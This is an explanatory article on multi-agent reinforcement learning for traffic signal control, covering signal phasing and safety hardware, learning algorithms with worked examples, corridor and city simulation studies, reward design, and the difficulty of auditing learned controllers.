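# Traffic signals run by multi-agent reinforcement learning: how the controllers behave and why they are hard to audit

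## How traffic signals work and how a controller learns to run them

A traffic signal divides the time at a road junction among streams of vehicles and pedestrians whose paths cross. Engineers usually fix the timings in advance or write rules for how the signal responds to detectors in the road. Since the 1990s researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score for each, and gradually learns to favour those that score well. In traffic control the program is usually a neural network, the actions are changes of the lights, and the score falls as queues and delays grow. Many recent systems put one learning program at each junction and train them side by side, which is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

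Almost all of the training and most of the testing takes place in simulators, though a few learned controllers have run real junctions. It is harder for a city, a regulator or an outside engineer to find out what a learned controller will do than what an older signal will do. If a side street waited ninety seconds at a conventional signal, they can look at a table of settings to see why. A learned controller has no such table, and its timings come from thousands of numerical weights that nobody chose individually. How much this matters depends partly on what the other equipment in the roadside cabinet already guarantees.

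### Phases, rings and barriers

The basic unit of signal control is the phase. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004), repeating the national rulebook, defines a phase as the green, yellow and clearance time assigned to one traffic movement or a combination of movements. Most US junctions have between two and eight phases.

The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signal Design Manual* (2025) sets out the standard arrangement for two crossing roads. Phases 2 and 6 are the two straight-ahead directions of the main road, and phases 4 and 8 are those of the side street. Phases 1 and 5 are protected left turns on the main road, and phases 3 and 7 are protected left turns on the side street. Left turns cross oncoming traffic in countries that drive on the right. The controller arranges these eight phases in two rings. One ring runs through 1, 2, 3 and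 4 in order, the other through 5, 6, 7 and 8, and each ring shows green to one phase at a time. A barrier separates the main-road phases from the side-street phases, and both rings must cross it together.

These rules determine which phases can be green at the same time. Eight phases make 28 possible pairs. The rings exclude the 12 pairs within the same ring, and the barrier excludes 8 more that would mix main road with side street. Eight pairs remain: 1 or 2 with 5 or 6, and 3 or 4 with 7 or 8. On the same side of the barrier, the two rings can change phases at different times. For example, if few vehicles are waiting to turn left in phase 1, it can end early, and phase 2 then starts while phase 5 is still running.

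Research papers on learned control use the word "phase" a little differently. *CROSS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a phase as a whole set of non-conflicting movements that receive green at once, so phases 2 and 6 of an Oregon junction, running together, would count as a single phase. Under this definition, the ring-and-barrier rules allow eight phases, and the learned controller repeatedly chooses one of them.

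### Timing limits and the conflict monitor

Each green also has a minimum and a maximum length. A minimum green gives drivers time to react and keeps the lights from changing sooner than they expect. Too short a minimum risks rear-end crashes. The first edition of the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced, gives typical minimums of 10 to 15 seconds for straight-ahead traffic on a fast main road and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. Pedestrians can make a much longer minimum necessary. Where people cross and have no push button, the green must last long enough for the whole crossing. A 60-foot crossing needs 24 seconds, with 7 seconds of "walk" and 17 seconds to cross at 3.5 feet per second. A maximum green limits how long everyone else waits, and typical values run from 15 seconds for a minor left turn to 70 for a fast main road.

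When a green ends, the signal shows yellow and then, usually, a short red clearance before a conflicting green begins. Engineers often call the clearance "all-red", although strictly it belongs only to the phase that is ending. The yellow has to last as long as a driver needs to react and brake, *t* + *v*/2*a*, where *t* is the reaction time, *v* the approach speed and *a* the braking rate. The red clearance has to last long enough for a car that has just entered the junction to leave it, (*W* + *L*)/*v*, where *W* is the width of the junction and *L* the length of the car. At 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second), with a reaction time of one second, braking at 10 feet per second squared, a 70-foot junction and a 20-foot car, the yellow is 3.2 seconds and the clearance 2.0.

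No vehicle on the waiting roads moves during those five seconds, so a program scored only on delay would gain by shortening them, but the rules prevent it. Under Wisconsin DOT's signal manual, the state's version of the national one, the yellow should last between 3 and 6 seconds, and its length may not vary from cycle to cycle within one timing plan. The red clearance may not shrink from cycle to cycle either, though a controller may lengthen it when a detector picks up a vehicle that is about to run the red.

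According to the U.S. Access Board, a conflict monitor, called a malfunction management unit in newer cabinets, sits beside the controller and checks the voltages for conflicting indications. The monitor responds to a fault whatever its source. *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor*, a patent, lists malfunctioning controllers, faulty switches, bad wiring and wrong supply voltages as sources of improper signals. When the monitor detects a conflict, it switches the junction from normal operation to flashing lights. In Texas these flash red in every direction, according to TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*. Jefferson County, Colorado, explains that the junction stays in this state until a technician repairs it. Wisconsin's rules require the flashing to continue even if the controller or the monitor is switched off.

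Technicians set up the monitor from the ring-and-barrier diagram, so it is independent of the software that chooses the phases. A neural network that called for two crossing greens would trip it just as a broken relay would. An outside examiner can therefore confirm protection against the worst error without examining the network. But the monitor only compares signals with one another and doesn't record how long anyone has waited, so a controller that gives the side street one lawful green every ten minutes will never trip it. It also won't detect a signal head that the wind has twisted towards the wrong road, a case that Jefferson County mentions.

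### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Within those limits, engineers have three established ways to decide when the lights change. Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan, which often varies by hour and day. It needs no detectors, and each green starts at a predictable time, which helps engineers coordinate nearby signals so that drivers meet several greens in a row. It cannot react to an unplanned surge in traffic.

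Actuated control responds to detectors, usually wire loops in the road surface. A vehicle that arrives at a red light places a call for its phase, and the controller skips any phase that nobody has called. After the minimum green, each further vehicle extends the phase by a few seconds, until a long enough gap appears in the traffic or the phase reaches its maximum. This logic is local and has a handful of settings, and its failures are easy to work out in advance. A broken detector normally registers a vehicle that never leaves, so its phase runs to the maximum in every cycle. The wasted time is limited, and anyone with the settings sheet can calculate the limit.

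Adaptive control recalculates signal timings from measured traffic. It adjusts the cycle (the time for one full round of phases), the split (each phase's share of the cycle) and the offset (the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next). SCOOT, a British system, predicts queues from detectors well upstream of the stop line and makes frequent small changes to all three. SCATS, from Sydney, adjusts the same settings based on how fully traffic uses each green. MOVA, which Britain's Transport Research Laboratory developed for isolated junctions, extends a green as long as this saves more delay than it causes. SCOOT and SCATS run in hundreds of cities, so learned controllers compete with systems that already work.

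Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* that many studies compare learned controllers only with fixed-time plans, although American practice mostly uses actuated control. A learned controller uses detectors and ought to beat a fixed-time plan, which uses none. The Federal Highway Administration lists coordinated actuated operation as a normal choice for busy suburban roads, although the review *Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a lack of coordination between junctions among the weaknesses of actuated control. The fair comparison on a busy suburban road is therefore with a properly tuned coordinated actuated system, and a large gain over a fixed-time plan is weak evidence of a learned controller's value.

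### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning requires a formal description of the task, usually a Markov decision process, which Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) explain in *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to using learned signal control on real streets. At each step the controller receives a description of the junction, such as the queue in each lane and the phase now showing green, and picks an action. In most studies the action is the next phase and how long to run it; in about a third it is a change to the cycle or the splits. Traffic then moves, partly by chance, and the controller receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The policy is the function from description to action, and training adjusts it to make the total reward as large as possible.

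Kwesiga and colleagues built a small controller for a simulated junction with ten approach lanes. Its input is eighteen numbers, made up of the vehicle count in each lane and eight entries for how long each current green has lasted. Its output is a choice among the eight permitted pairs of phases. Before each choice, software outside the network rules out any pair that the minimum greens, clearance times or barrier do not allow, a step called action masking. The reward is the negative of the total delay, scaled by a fixed maximum. The network has hidden layers of 64, 128 and 256 units which, if fully connected, give it roughly 45,000 adjustable weights. None of the inputs describes pedestrians, so they can affect the controller's choices only through the limits that engineers impose from outside.

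Rewards in the near future count for more than distant ones. The controller maximises the discounted return, a sum in which the reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*k*, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.95, a queue fourteen decisions away counts for a little under half as much as a queue now. Kwesiga and colleagues use 0.99, which puts the halfway point at about sixty-nine decisions. If the controller decides every ten seconds, the halfway point is a little over two minutes ahead with 0.95 and more than eleven minutes ahead with 0.99. The discount factor is not visible at the roadside, but it helps determine whether a controller allows a long queue now to avoid a worse one later.

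### One decision with numbers

Suppose a junction can choose between two phases, north–south and east–west. Eight vehicles are queued northbound, with seven already standing on the road they would enter, and six are queued southbound, with five ahead. Three are queued eastbound with none ahead, and four westbound with one ahead.

| Movement | Queue | Vehicles on exit road | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
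| Northbound | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Southbound | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Eastbound | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Westbound | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The last column gives the pressure of each movement, which is the number of vehicles queued upstream minus the number queued downstream. The total is 2 for north–south and 6 for east–west. Max-pressure control, a well-known adaptive rule, serves the phase with the greatest total, so it gives green to east–west, although twice as many vehicles wait on the north–south road. The northbound and southbound exits are already filling up, so most vehicles released there would join the back of the next queue, whereas the seven on the east–west road have room ahead.

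The rule needs only eight counts and some subtraction, so anybody with the counts can check the choice. But it ignores vehicles that have yet to arrive. In an example from *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), two vehicles wait north–south and one waits east–west, so a controller using present counts serves north–south. Four more vehicles are about to arrive on the east–west road, perhaps within half a minute, which would bring its total to five. Much of the case for learning rests on situations like this, where the best action depends on what happens next and a fixed formula has no term for it.

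A deep Q-network, or DQN, is meant to account for the later effects of each choice. It is a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each phase the controller could choose, which is the discounted return from choosing that phase now and choosing well from then on. The controller picks the phase with the highest Q-value, but during training it sometimes picks at random to gather experience of phases with low Q-values.

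Training corrects the estimates against events. Let the controller at the junction in the table serve east–west, and let the reward be the negative of the total queue, as it is in *CROSS*: 8 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 21, so −21. Suppose that at the next decision the network's best estimate for the new situation is −180. The corrected figure for the first decision, the target, is then

−21 + 0.95 × (−180) = −21 − 171 = −192.

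If the network had previously estimated the value of serving east–west at −200, that estimate was 8 too low, and training adjusts the weights slightly to move it towards −192. With this discount factor, a queue of nine vehicles at every decision for ever adds up to 9/0.05 = 180, so an estimate of −180 in effect predicts that the queue of 21 vehicles will shrink to about nine.

A network that corrects its forecasts using its own later forecasts can easily go wrong. DQN therefore computes the target with a slightly older copy of the network, which is kept fixed for a while. It also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive moments at one junction are too similar to be very informative. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes both techniques and how they fail when the environment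 keeps changing.

Kwesiga and colleagues instead use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains two networks. The actor outputs a probability for each phase, and the critic estimates how good the present situation is overall. With the same numbers, if the critic's estimate was −200 before the decision and −180 after it, serving east–west did better than expected by −21 − 171 + 200 = 8. This difference is called the advantage. When it is positive, the actor should choose that phase more often in such situations.

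The "proximal" part of PPO limits how much an update can raise the probability of an action. Suppose the actor had given east–west a probability of 0.30 and an update would raise it to 0.45, a ratio of 1.5. Kwesiga and colleagues set the limit at 0.2, so the training score stops improving once the ratio passes 1.2, which here is a probability of 0.36. This keeps one lucky outcome from changing the policy much. Training is steadier as a result, which is partly why PPO and its relatives have become common in signal control.

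A DQN outputs a score for each phase and PPO outputs a probability for each, rather than anything like a timing plan. These outputs show an engineer which phase the controller prefers and by how much, but not why.

### Many junctions learning at once

A single junction hides the harder half of the problem. Vehicles that leave one signal arrive at the next, and no controller receives a full picture of the town. The usual formulation for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that *CROSS* uses, there is one agent per junction and one true state of the whole road network, which no agent observes. Each agent receives its own local observation, chooses a phase by its policy, and gets its own reward. All the choices together move the network to its next state. The aim is the policy that maximises the expected sum, over all agents and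 all steps, of the discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ Σ_i Σ_t γ^t · r_i(t) ]

where *i* runs over the junctions and *t* over the decisions.

A controller may observe only a short stretch of road. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measure queues with detectors that reach 50 metres back from the junction, which is room for six or seven vehicles per lane at about 25 feet each. Once that stretch is full, the measured queue and the penalty based on it stop growing, so a lane with ten waiting vehicles would look much the same to the controller as a lane with thirty.

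Using a single agent to coordinate all the junctions in a town does not scale, because the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of junctions. With eight phase pairs per junction, a five-by-five grid has 8^25 combinations, about 4 × 10^22, at every step. Chu and colleagues also point out that sending every measurement to one place and waiting for an answer causes delays and adds more chances of failure.

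At the other extreme, in independent learning, each junction learns alone and treats the other junctions as part of its environment. This scales to any number of junctions, but it breaks a mathematical assumption behind the learning method, that the same action in the same situation leads to the same spread of results. Suppose two junctions are a block apart. Early in training the eastern one happens to hold its green for a long time, so the western one learns that releasing a long column of vehicles eastwards works well. The eastern controller meanwhile learns to switch more often, so the columns now meet a red light, back up along the connecting road and block the western exit. With the same queues in front of it, the western controller takes the same action as before but gets a worse result, because its neighbour has changed. Changes in the western controller affect the eastern one's results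 in the same way.

DQN handles this badly because its store of past steps fills up with records of how neighbours used to behave, and the network keeps learning from them. Chu and colleagues addressed the problem with advantage actor-critic, an older method related to PPO. They gave each agent its neighbours' observations and most recent action probabilities as extra inputs. The agents still adapted to one another, but these inputs gave each one some indication of what its neighbours were about to do. They also scaled down rewards from junctions farther away so that each agent concentrated on traffic it could affect. In simulations of a large artificial grid and of Monaco's road network, the method outperformed both independent actor-critic agents and independent Q-learners.

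Parameter sharing is the most common compromise. Researchers train one policy on the pooled experience of all junctions and then run a copy at each. Every copy acts on its own local observations, so two junctions with the same network can behave quite differently at the same moment. Pooling supplies far more experience per weight, and although neighbours still change during training, they change in step. Sharing works less well where junctions differ. A policy for identical crossroads may not even fit a T-junction, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a single shared policy lacks the capacity to handle varied layouts and demand well. In a system of fifty junctions, an auditor has one network to study instead of fifty, but any fault in it is present at every junction.

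Controllers need not run the same way they were trained. Some researchers train them centrally, with information from the whole road network, and then let each junction act on local data alone. Information that was available only during training may still shape such a controller's behaviour, and an auditor could not detect this from its inputs during operation.

### The simulators

A reinforcement learning controller makes many mistakes as it learns, and no city will allow that on its streets. It trains in simulation instead, commonly for thousands of episodes. Two simulators dominate the work. SUMO, an open-source program, models each vehicle separately, with rules for how drivers follow the car in front, and lets outside software read the traffic and set the lights while the simulation runs. CityFlow also models individual vehicles, but it was built for reinforcement learning on large road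 networks, where speed matters more than fine detail. Simulation speed limits training, so Xu and colleagues replaced their vehicle-by-vehicle simulator with a coarser model that tracks flows by lane, and reported that training ran more than thirty times faster.

The choice of simulator also affects how delay is measured and how drivers behave. SUMO does not report delay directly, so Kwesiga and colleagues used its figure for time lost relative to free-flowing traffic. They modeled a hypothetical junction and kept SUMO's default driver settings. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it leaves open how well the results would carry over to a real street. Researchers call the loss of performance between simulation and the street the sim-to-real gap. Because of this gap, a builder's own test results, however thorough, reflect both the controller and one model of traffic.

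### What an audit has to establish

In an audit, someone other than the builder examines a controller to establish what it does, why, and whether it meets stated rules. Chen, Fang and Sadeh treat auditing as a condition for deployment. They expect that authorities will not trust learned controllers without assurance that the controllers comply with standards such as minimum green times, and they want signal plans that the people responsible can inspect and adjust.

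Whether a controller follows the timing rules is the easiest thing to audit. Anyone can film a junction or read its log and check that every yellow has the same length, every green reaches its minimum and no forbidden pair of phases appears. But a clean log covers only the situations that arose during the recording. Limits set outside the neural network, in the controller software or the monitor, give much stronger assurance, and an auditor can inspect them without understanding how the network works.

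Behaviour in rare conditions is harder to audit, because the log lacks the cases that matter most. A stuck detector has a known effect on an actuated signal, but the only way to find its effect on a learned controller with tens of thousands of weights is to feed in the false reading and watch what happens. Unusual traffic raises the same difficulty. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one version of their controller on a single pattern of origins and destinations and found that it performed well on similar patterns but deteriorated on very different ones. A version trained on many patterns beat a well-tuned actuated signal even on demand unlike anything in its training. The two versions might look the same from the street on an ordinary day, so an auditor would need to know the training data or have a copy of the controller to test.

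A controller can give the same green light for different reasons. In the table, max-pressure control serves east–west because the northbound and southbound exits are filling up. A neural network might serve east–west for that reason, because the north–south green has already run for a long time, or because of some regularity in its training traffic that has nothing to do with this street. To tell these reasons apart, an auditor has to change one input at a time, for instance by setting the exit roads to empty and leaving the queues alone, and see whether the decision changes. That requires permission to run the network on invented inputs, because watching the street with a camera is not enough. Even a past decision can't be reconstructed unless the operator kept a record of the inputs at that moment.

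An audit can examine every junction thoroughly and still miss the effect on the whole network. If each agent's reward counts only its own queues, a controller can score well by passing vehicles on quickly to roads that have no room for them. Serving the longer queue in the worked example would do this, improving the north–south figures while moving the vehicles to the next junctions. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to measure travel times and queues on neighbouring streets, including side roads outside the scheme, and compare them with the same streets under a competent alternative at similar traffic levels. Few cities routinely collect such data, and the operator who holds most of it is often also the body being audited.

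## How separate controllers come to act together: the Bristol corridor experiment

Effects that pass from one junction to the next are easiest to study on a single street. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder and colleagues, University of Bristol, 2026) simulates a main road crossed by evenly spaced side roads, with a signal at each crossing. Vehicles arrive at random at a chosen average rate and never turn. Each junction has two phases, one for the main road and one for the side road. Every 17 seconds, all the junctions simultaneously decide whether to keep their current phase or switch. A switch takes 2 seconds of yellow and leaves 15 seconds of green.

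The researchers trained three kinds of controller with PPO. The central controller receives the traffic density on every road and sets all the lights, and its reward is the negative of the total queue. In the independent version, each junction has its own network, which receives only the densities on its own incoming lanes and has the negative of its own queues as its reward. The parameter-sharing version is the same, except that every junction runs a copy of one network. Junctions do not pass information to each other in the independent or parameter-sharing version. Training took 500 simulated runs of 10,000 seconds each. Every run had 700 vehicles an hour on each approach, close to the most that the baseline, max-pressure control, could handle.

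### Which demands a controller can serve

Most studies test controllers at one level of traffic and compare average travel times. Song and colleagues object that the average means little when more vehicles arrive than a controller can serve. Suppose a junction can pass 700 vehicles an hour from one road and 800 arrive. The queue grows by 100 vehicles every hour, so a driver who arrives after one hour waits about 9 minutes and a driver who arrives after ten hours waits about 86. The average wait is about 4 minutes in a one-hour test and 43 minutes in a ten-hour test, so the result depends mostly on how long the simulation runs.

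Comparing controllers' travel times makes sense only at traffic demands that all of them can handle, so the Bristol corridor experiment begins with each controller's capacity region, the set of demands under which its queues stay stable. On this street, a demand is a pair of numbers, the flow on the side roads and the flow on the main road. An unlimited backup queue at each entrance holds the vehicles that cannot enter when the street is full, and the statistics of these queues show whether a given pair is within capacity.

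With three junctions, all three learned controllers stayed stable over a substantially larger set of demands than max-pressure, although they had trained on only one pair of demands. Max-pressure was weakest when the main road was busy, which Song and colleagues attribute to main-road vehicles having to pass three signals instead of one. Yellow time may also play a part. At about two seconds per vehicle, a junction that switches at every decision can pass some 790 vehicles an hour from each approach, while one that switches at every second decision loses less time and can pass about 850. The max-pressure rule does not account for time lost in switching, whereas a learned controller trains on queues that this lost time lengthens.

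The researchers then compared travel times at demands adding up to 1,400 vehicles an hour, inside the regions of all three learned controllers. The central controller was always fastest, as expected, and the independent controllers were only slightly slower. The parameter-sharing controller became slower relative to the others as main-road traffic grew. Its single policy has to suit both the two end junctions, which receive random traffic from outside, and the middle junction, where the main-road traffic comes entirely from its neighbours.

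### Thirteen junctions and a green wave

A parameter-sharing controller will run at any number of junctions with the same layout. Song and colleagues trained one on three junctions, then put a copy at each of thirteen. They sent 800 vehicles an hour east along the main road, none west, and 100 an hour each way on every side road. They varied the distance between junctions from 200 to 2,000 metres and measured the zero-stop ratio, the share of eastbound vehicles that drove the whole main road without stopping. Engineers call the run of green lights that makes this possible a green wave.

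The share of vehicles that got through all thirteen junctions without stopping rose at first with the distance between junctions, peaked at about 57 per cent at 700 metres, and was about 43 per cent at very long distances. About 93 per cent of vehicles get through a single junction without stopping, so if stops at the thirteen junctions were independent, about 39 per cent (0.93^13) would get through them all. The thirteenth root of 0.57 is about 0.96, so at the best spacing roughly 4 per cent of drivers stopped at a typical junction instead of 7 per cent.

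Song and colleagues explain that groups of vehicles, called platoons, link the controllers by passing through their junctions in sequence. A red light gathers vehicles into a group, which leaves with a gap behind it. At the next junction, the group raises the density on the incoming lane, which favours keeping the main road green, and the gap is a good moment to give the side road a green light. The group's own approach therefore helps produce the green light it meets. This would also account for the effect of distance. Over 200 metres, a group needs about 14 seconds, less than one decision interval, so it can arrive before the controller can respond. Over 2,000 metres, faster drivers pull away from slower ones, and arrivals begin to look random again. The best distance, 700 metres, takes about 50 seconds to drive, close to three decision intervals, but the researchers found no clean relationship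 with the signal period.

This may be coordination or just the result of vehicles arriving in groups. An ordinary actuated signal also holds its green while vehicles keep coming and might produce much the same peak, but the experiment on the thirteen-junction street included neither such a signal nor max-pressure. It also lacked a controller trained at an isolated junction and copied to all thirteen, which would show whether training beside other junctions contributed anything. Song and colleagues suggest that the controllers can reach a "theoretical near-optimum", but they judge this against the figure for independent stops. On a one-way street, an engineer can create a green wave by delaying each green by the driving time from the previous junction. With 60 seconds of main-road green in every 80, up to three-quarters of drivers would reach the first signal on green and, if the groups held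 together, pass the other twelve without stopping. Compared with that, 0.57 is respectable but not obviously close to the best possible.

An auditor who examined one of these controllers would find no trace of the green wave. The network uses the densities on a few lanes to decide whether to keep the current signal phase or switch, and it has no input for the distance to the next signal. The same weights give a ratio of 0.57 on one street and 0.43 on another. An auditor who tested a single junction with random arrivals would get 0.93 and wrongly predict 0.39 for the whole street. Only a simulation of the entire street, or records of individual vehicles driving along it, would reveal the difference. If a city later lengthens the pedestrian crossing time at the fourth junction, the groups of vehicles that reach the fifth will change, and drivers may stop there more often even though nobody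 has changed the fifth junction's software.

### Good local choices that fill the next road

Controllers that respond only to their own lanes can also interfere with each other. For example, a short road between a western and an eastern junction has room for 12 vehicles and already holds 2. At the western junction, 10 vehicles wait to go east along this road and 9 wait on the cross street, whose exits are clear. One green releases up to 10 vehicles. Meanwhile, the eastern controller is giving green to its side street, where 15 vehicles wait, so nothing leaves the connecting road. After that green, 5 vehicles remain on the side street.

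If the western junction serves the main road, 9 vehicles remain in its own queues and the connecting road is full. If it serves the cross street, 10 remain and the connecting road still holds 2. The better choice depends on what the reward includes:

| Reward of the western controller | Main road green | Cross street green | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own queues | −9 | −10 | Main road |
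| Its own queues and those on its exit roads | −21 | −12 | Cross street |
| Its own queues plus 0.75 × the eastern junction's queues | −21.75 | −15.25 | Cross street |

Under the first reward, the western controller gains one vehicle by filling the road between the two junctions, and the eastern controller has an equally good local reason to keep that road's traffic waiting. This does little harm if the next green at the eastern junction clears the road. But if the eastern side street keeps refilling and getting the green instead, the western junction's eastbound green is wasted, and a driver who enters that junction without room to leave it blocks the cross street too. A queue that reaches back into the junction behind it is called spillback. A western controller with a discount factor near 1 will learn to avoid some of this, because a blocked exit eventually lengthens its own queue. However,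 its reward never includes delay that falls only on the eastern side street.

Older rules have the same weakness. Back-pressure control, a close relative of max-pressure, is proven to keep queues stable, but the proof assumes roads have unlimited capacity. Gregoire, Qian and colleagues (2013) showed in *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* that congestion spreads when roads can fill up, and proposed a pressure formula that accounts for each road's capacity.

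On the Bristol street, signals affected one another even without spillback. The 700-metre roads had ample room for queues, yet the share of drivers who never stopped depended on the spacing between junctions, because each signal shaped the arrivals at the next. *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that independent controllers can do as well as a central one whenever no spillback occurs, but the proof assumes that without spillback the traffic at one junction has no influence on the next. The practical claim that spillback makes coordination necessary is more defensible than the theorem, since most of the delay that coordination can save arises when roads are nearly full.

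### Coordination by design

Designers can make a controller take account of its neighbours through its observations, its reward, or both. In 2019, Chu and colleagues gave each agent its neighbours' observations and recent action probabilities, and also multiplied the reward of a junction *d* steps away by α^*d*, with α = 0.75. A neighbour's queue therefore counts three-quarters as much as the agent's own, and a queue two junctions away counts a little over half as much. Setting α to 0 rewards each agent only for its own junction, and setting it to 1 gives every agent the same reward.

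In the researchers' simulation of Monaco, with 30 signals, the average delay at a junction was 23.5 seconds per vehicle with the coordinated method, 60.7 with independent actor-critic agents, and 65.5 with a greedy rule that serves the phase with the most approaching vehicles. Over whole trips, however, the independent agents did worse than the greedy rule. Delays were 114 seconds with the coordinated method, 144 with the greedy rule, and 165 with the independent agents. The researchers suspect that independent agents at upstream junctions maximised their own flow and so congested the centre, as in the two-junction example but across a district.

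A more recent system, *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026), uses the second reward in the table, the negative of the queues on both incoming and outgoing lanes. One junction's outgoing lanes are the next one's incoming lanes, so each controller is also penalised for some of the queues at neighbouring junctions. Each controller also receives its neighbours' traffic data, and a part of its neural network called an attention mechanism computes how much weight to give each neighbour at a given moment. In simulations of Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, the last with 196 junctions, CoordLight had the lowest average travel time on six of seven traffic datasets and tied for lowest on the seventh. On the busiest Jinan dataset, travel time averaged 199 seconds, against 218 for the next-best method and 274 for max-pressure.

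These results are weaker evidence for coordination than they seem. CoordLight also uses a richer description of each queue, and adding that description to independent PPO learners shortened travel times too. CoordLight trains a separate policy for each dataset, so the tests don't show how a policy copes with traffic unlike its own. In New York, average travel times ranged from 748 to 1,660 seconds in simulations that lasted only an hour, and vehicles still on the road at the end were counted as if they had finished then. Some of the New York demands may lie outside the weaker controllers' capacity regions, in which case the Bristol objection would apply.

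The clearest evidence that the reach of the reward matters comes from a simulation of Sheppard Avenue in Toronto by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hop Upstream Anticipatory Traffic Signal Control With Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward includes vehicles that have not yet reached the junction's own roads, in proportion to the share likely to come that way. Suppose 10 vehicles queue on the approach to a signal. One junction upstream, 20 more queue, half of which will turn towards it, and two junctions upstream there are 30, of which 40 per cent will follow the 20. The total is then

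10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = 10 + 10 + 6 = 26.

In matrix form this is Σ_k (P^k)ᵀQ for *k* from 0 to *h*, where Q lists the queues, P holds the turning shares, and *h* is how many junctions upstream the sum covers. The reward adds this up over all the junction's approaches and takes the negative, and the controller observes equally far upstream.

Of the twelve signals in the simulated area, learned controllers ran the four most prone to congestion and the city's own timing plan ran the rest. When the city's plan ran all twelve, drivers spent a total of 2,303 hours in the network, including time queuing to enter it. With learned controllers whose reward covered only their own approaches, the total was 4,383 hours, nearly twice as much. It fell to 3,214 hours when the reward also covered one junction upstream, 2,170 with two, and 1,878 with three, 19 per cent less than under the city's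 plan. All four versions learned with PPO, so the same method produced controllers both far worse and somewhat better than Toronto's existing plan. In artificial street networks, Li and colleagues found that extending the reward upstream made almost no difference when traffic was light.

Even the best version made some drivers worse off. Queues shortened greatly at the highway exit, the largest source of trips, but grew on the road out of a shopping mall and on one westbound approach. Li and colleagues consider these losses worth the gain, though a city might want to make that judgement itself. An outsider checking the figures would also find that two sources disagree on queuing time. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the same total times as the researchers'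 own copy of the article. But it puts queuing at 1,171 hours under the city's plan and 901 under the learned controllers, while the researchers' copy has 1,312 and 880.

A badly chosen reward can do more harm than one that leaves out neighbouring junctions. PressLight, an earlier method with a pressure-based reward, took 8,116 hours in the Toronto simulation. Li and colleagues blame its reward, under which a controller can score better by holding vehicles back upstream. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* that the position of the detectors can have a similar effect. If detectors cover only short turning lanes near the stop line, a controller can improve its score by keeping vehicles just upstream of the detectors, where they aren't counted.

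### Coordinated against independent learners

Testing coordinated and independent methods on the same tasks helps show whether coordination is always worth building in. Ault and Sharon (2021) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* with RESCO, a benchmark that uses SUMO simulations of Cologne and Ingolstadt with calibrated traffic. They compared independent DQN and PPO learners with two coordinated methods, MPLight and FMA2C. MPLight shares one policy among all junctions and uses pressure as its reward. FMA2C extends the method of Chu and colleagues by adding managing agents that set goals for whole regions. The table gives the average delay per vehicle, in seconds, on the four tasks with several junctions.

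| Road network | Independent DQN | Independent PPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne district | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt district | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |

An independent learner performed best every time. But FMA2C beat independent DQN by 44 per cent on an artificial grid like the one its designers had used. Ault and Sharon concluded that results on artificial grids are a poor guide to performance on realistic streets, where independent learners are more robust.

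The test does not isolate the effect of coordination, because the methods differed in other ways. The independent learners received detailed data on every lane and had neural network layers that combined it efficiently, which Ault and Sharon suspect explains part of their advantage. Ault and Sharon also kept the training settings constant instead of tuning them to each road network. MPLight's training broke down on irregular street layouts, probably because one policy had to fit very different junctions. The Bristol parameter-sharing controller had a mild form of the same problem even though its junctions were identical.

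The figures also come from each method's best training episode, not its last. In the Ingolstadt district, MPLight reached 78 seconds but later worsened to more than 200. Independent PPO has the best figure for the Cologne corridor, yet it failed to converge there. Over the final ten episodes, independent DQN did best on every task except the Cologne district. An auditor would need to know which snapshot of a network the builder installed, since two snapshots from the same training run can behave very differently. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), which uses RESCO to search for better rewards, also scores each reward by the best of up to forty training episodes.

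Later comparisons have not settled the matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023) reproduced the RESCO results only approximately and found none of the severe instability that RESCO reported for PPO, so that instability may come from one implementation. CoordLight's strong results for cooperating controllers come from regular grids of identical junctions, where coordinated methods had already done well.

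Junctions can also coordinate by planning together instead of by learning joint behaviour. In the system of Nguyen and colleagues, a neural network predicts the queues that would follow from a proposed sequence of phases. The junctions take turns to revise their sequences, each keeping the others' plans fixed and minimising the same predicted cost for the whole network. The system applies the first phase of the plan, then plans again from new measurements. On a simulated grid and a more irregular network of 21 junctions, with crashes or breakdowns blocking lanes, it had a shorter average travel time than fixed-time control, max-pressure and five reinforcement learning controllers in every scenario. It had the advantage of receiving the location of each blockage immediately. Such a planner is useful to auditors because it can log its predicted queue for every lane at every step, and anyone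 with detector data can compare the prediction with the queue that formed.

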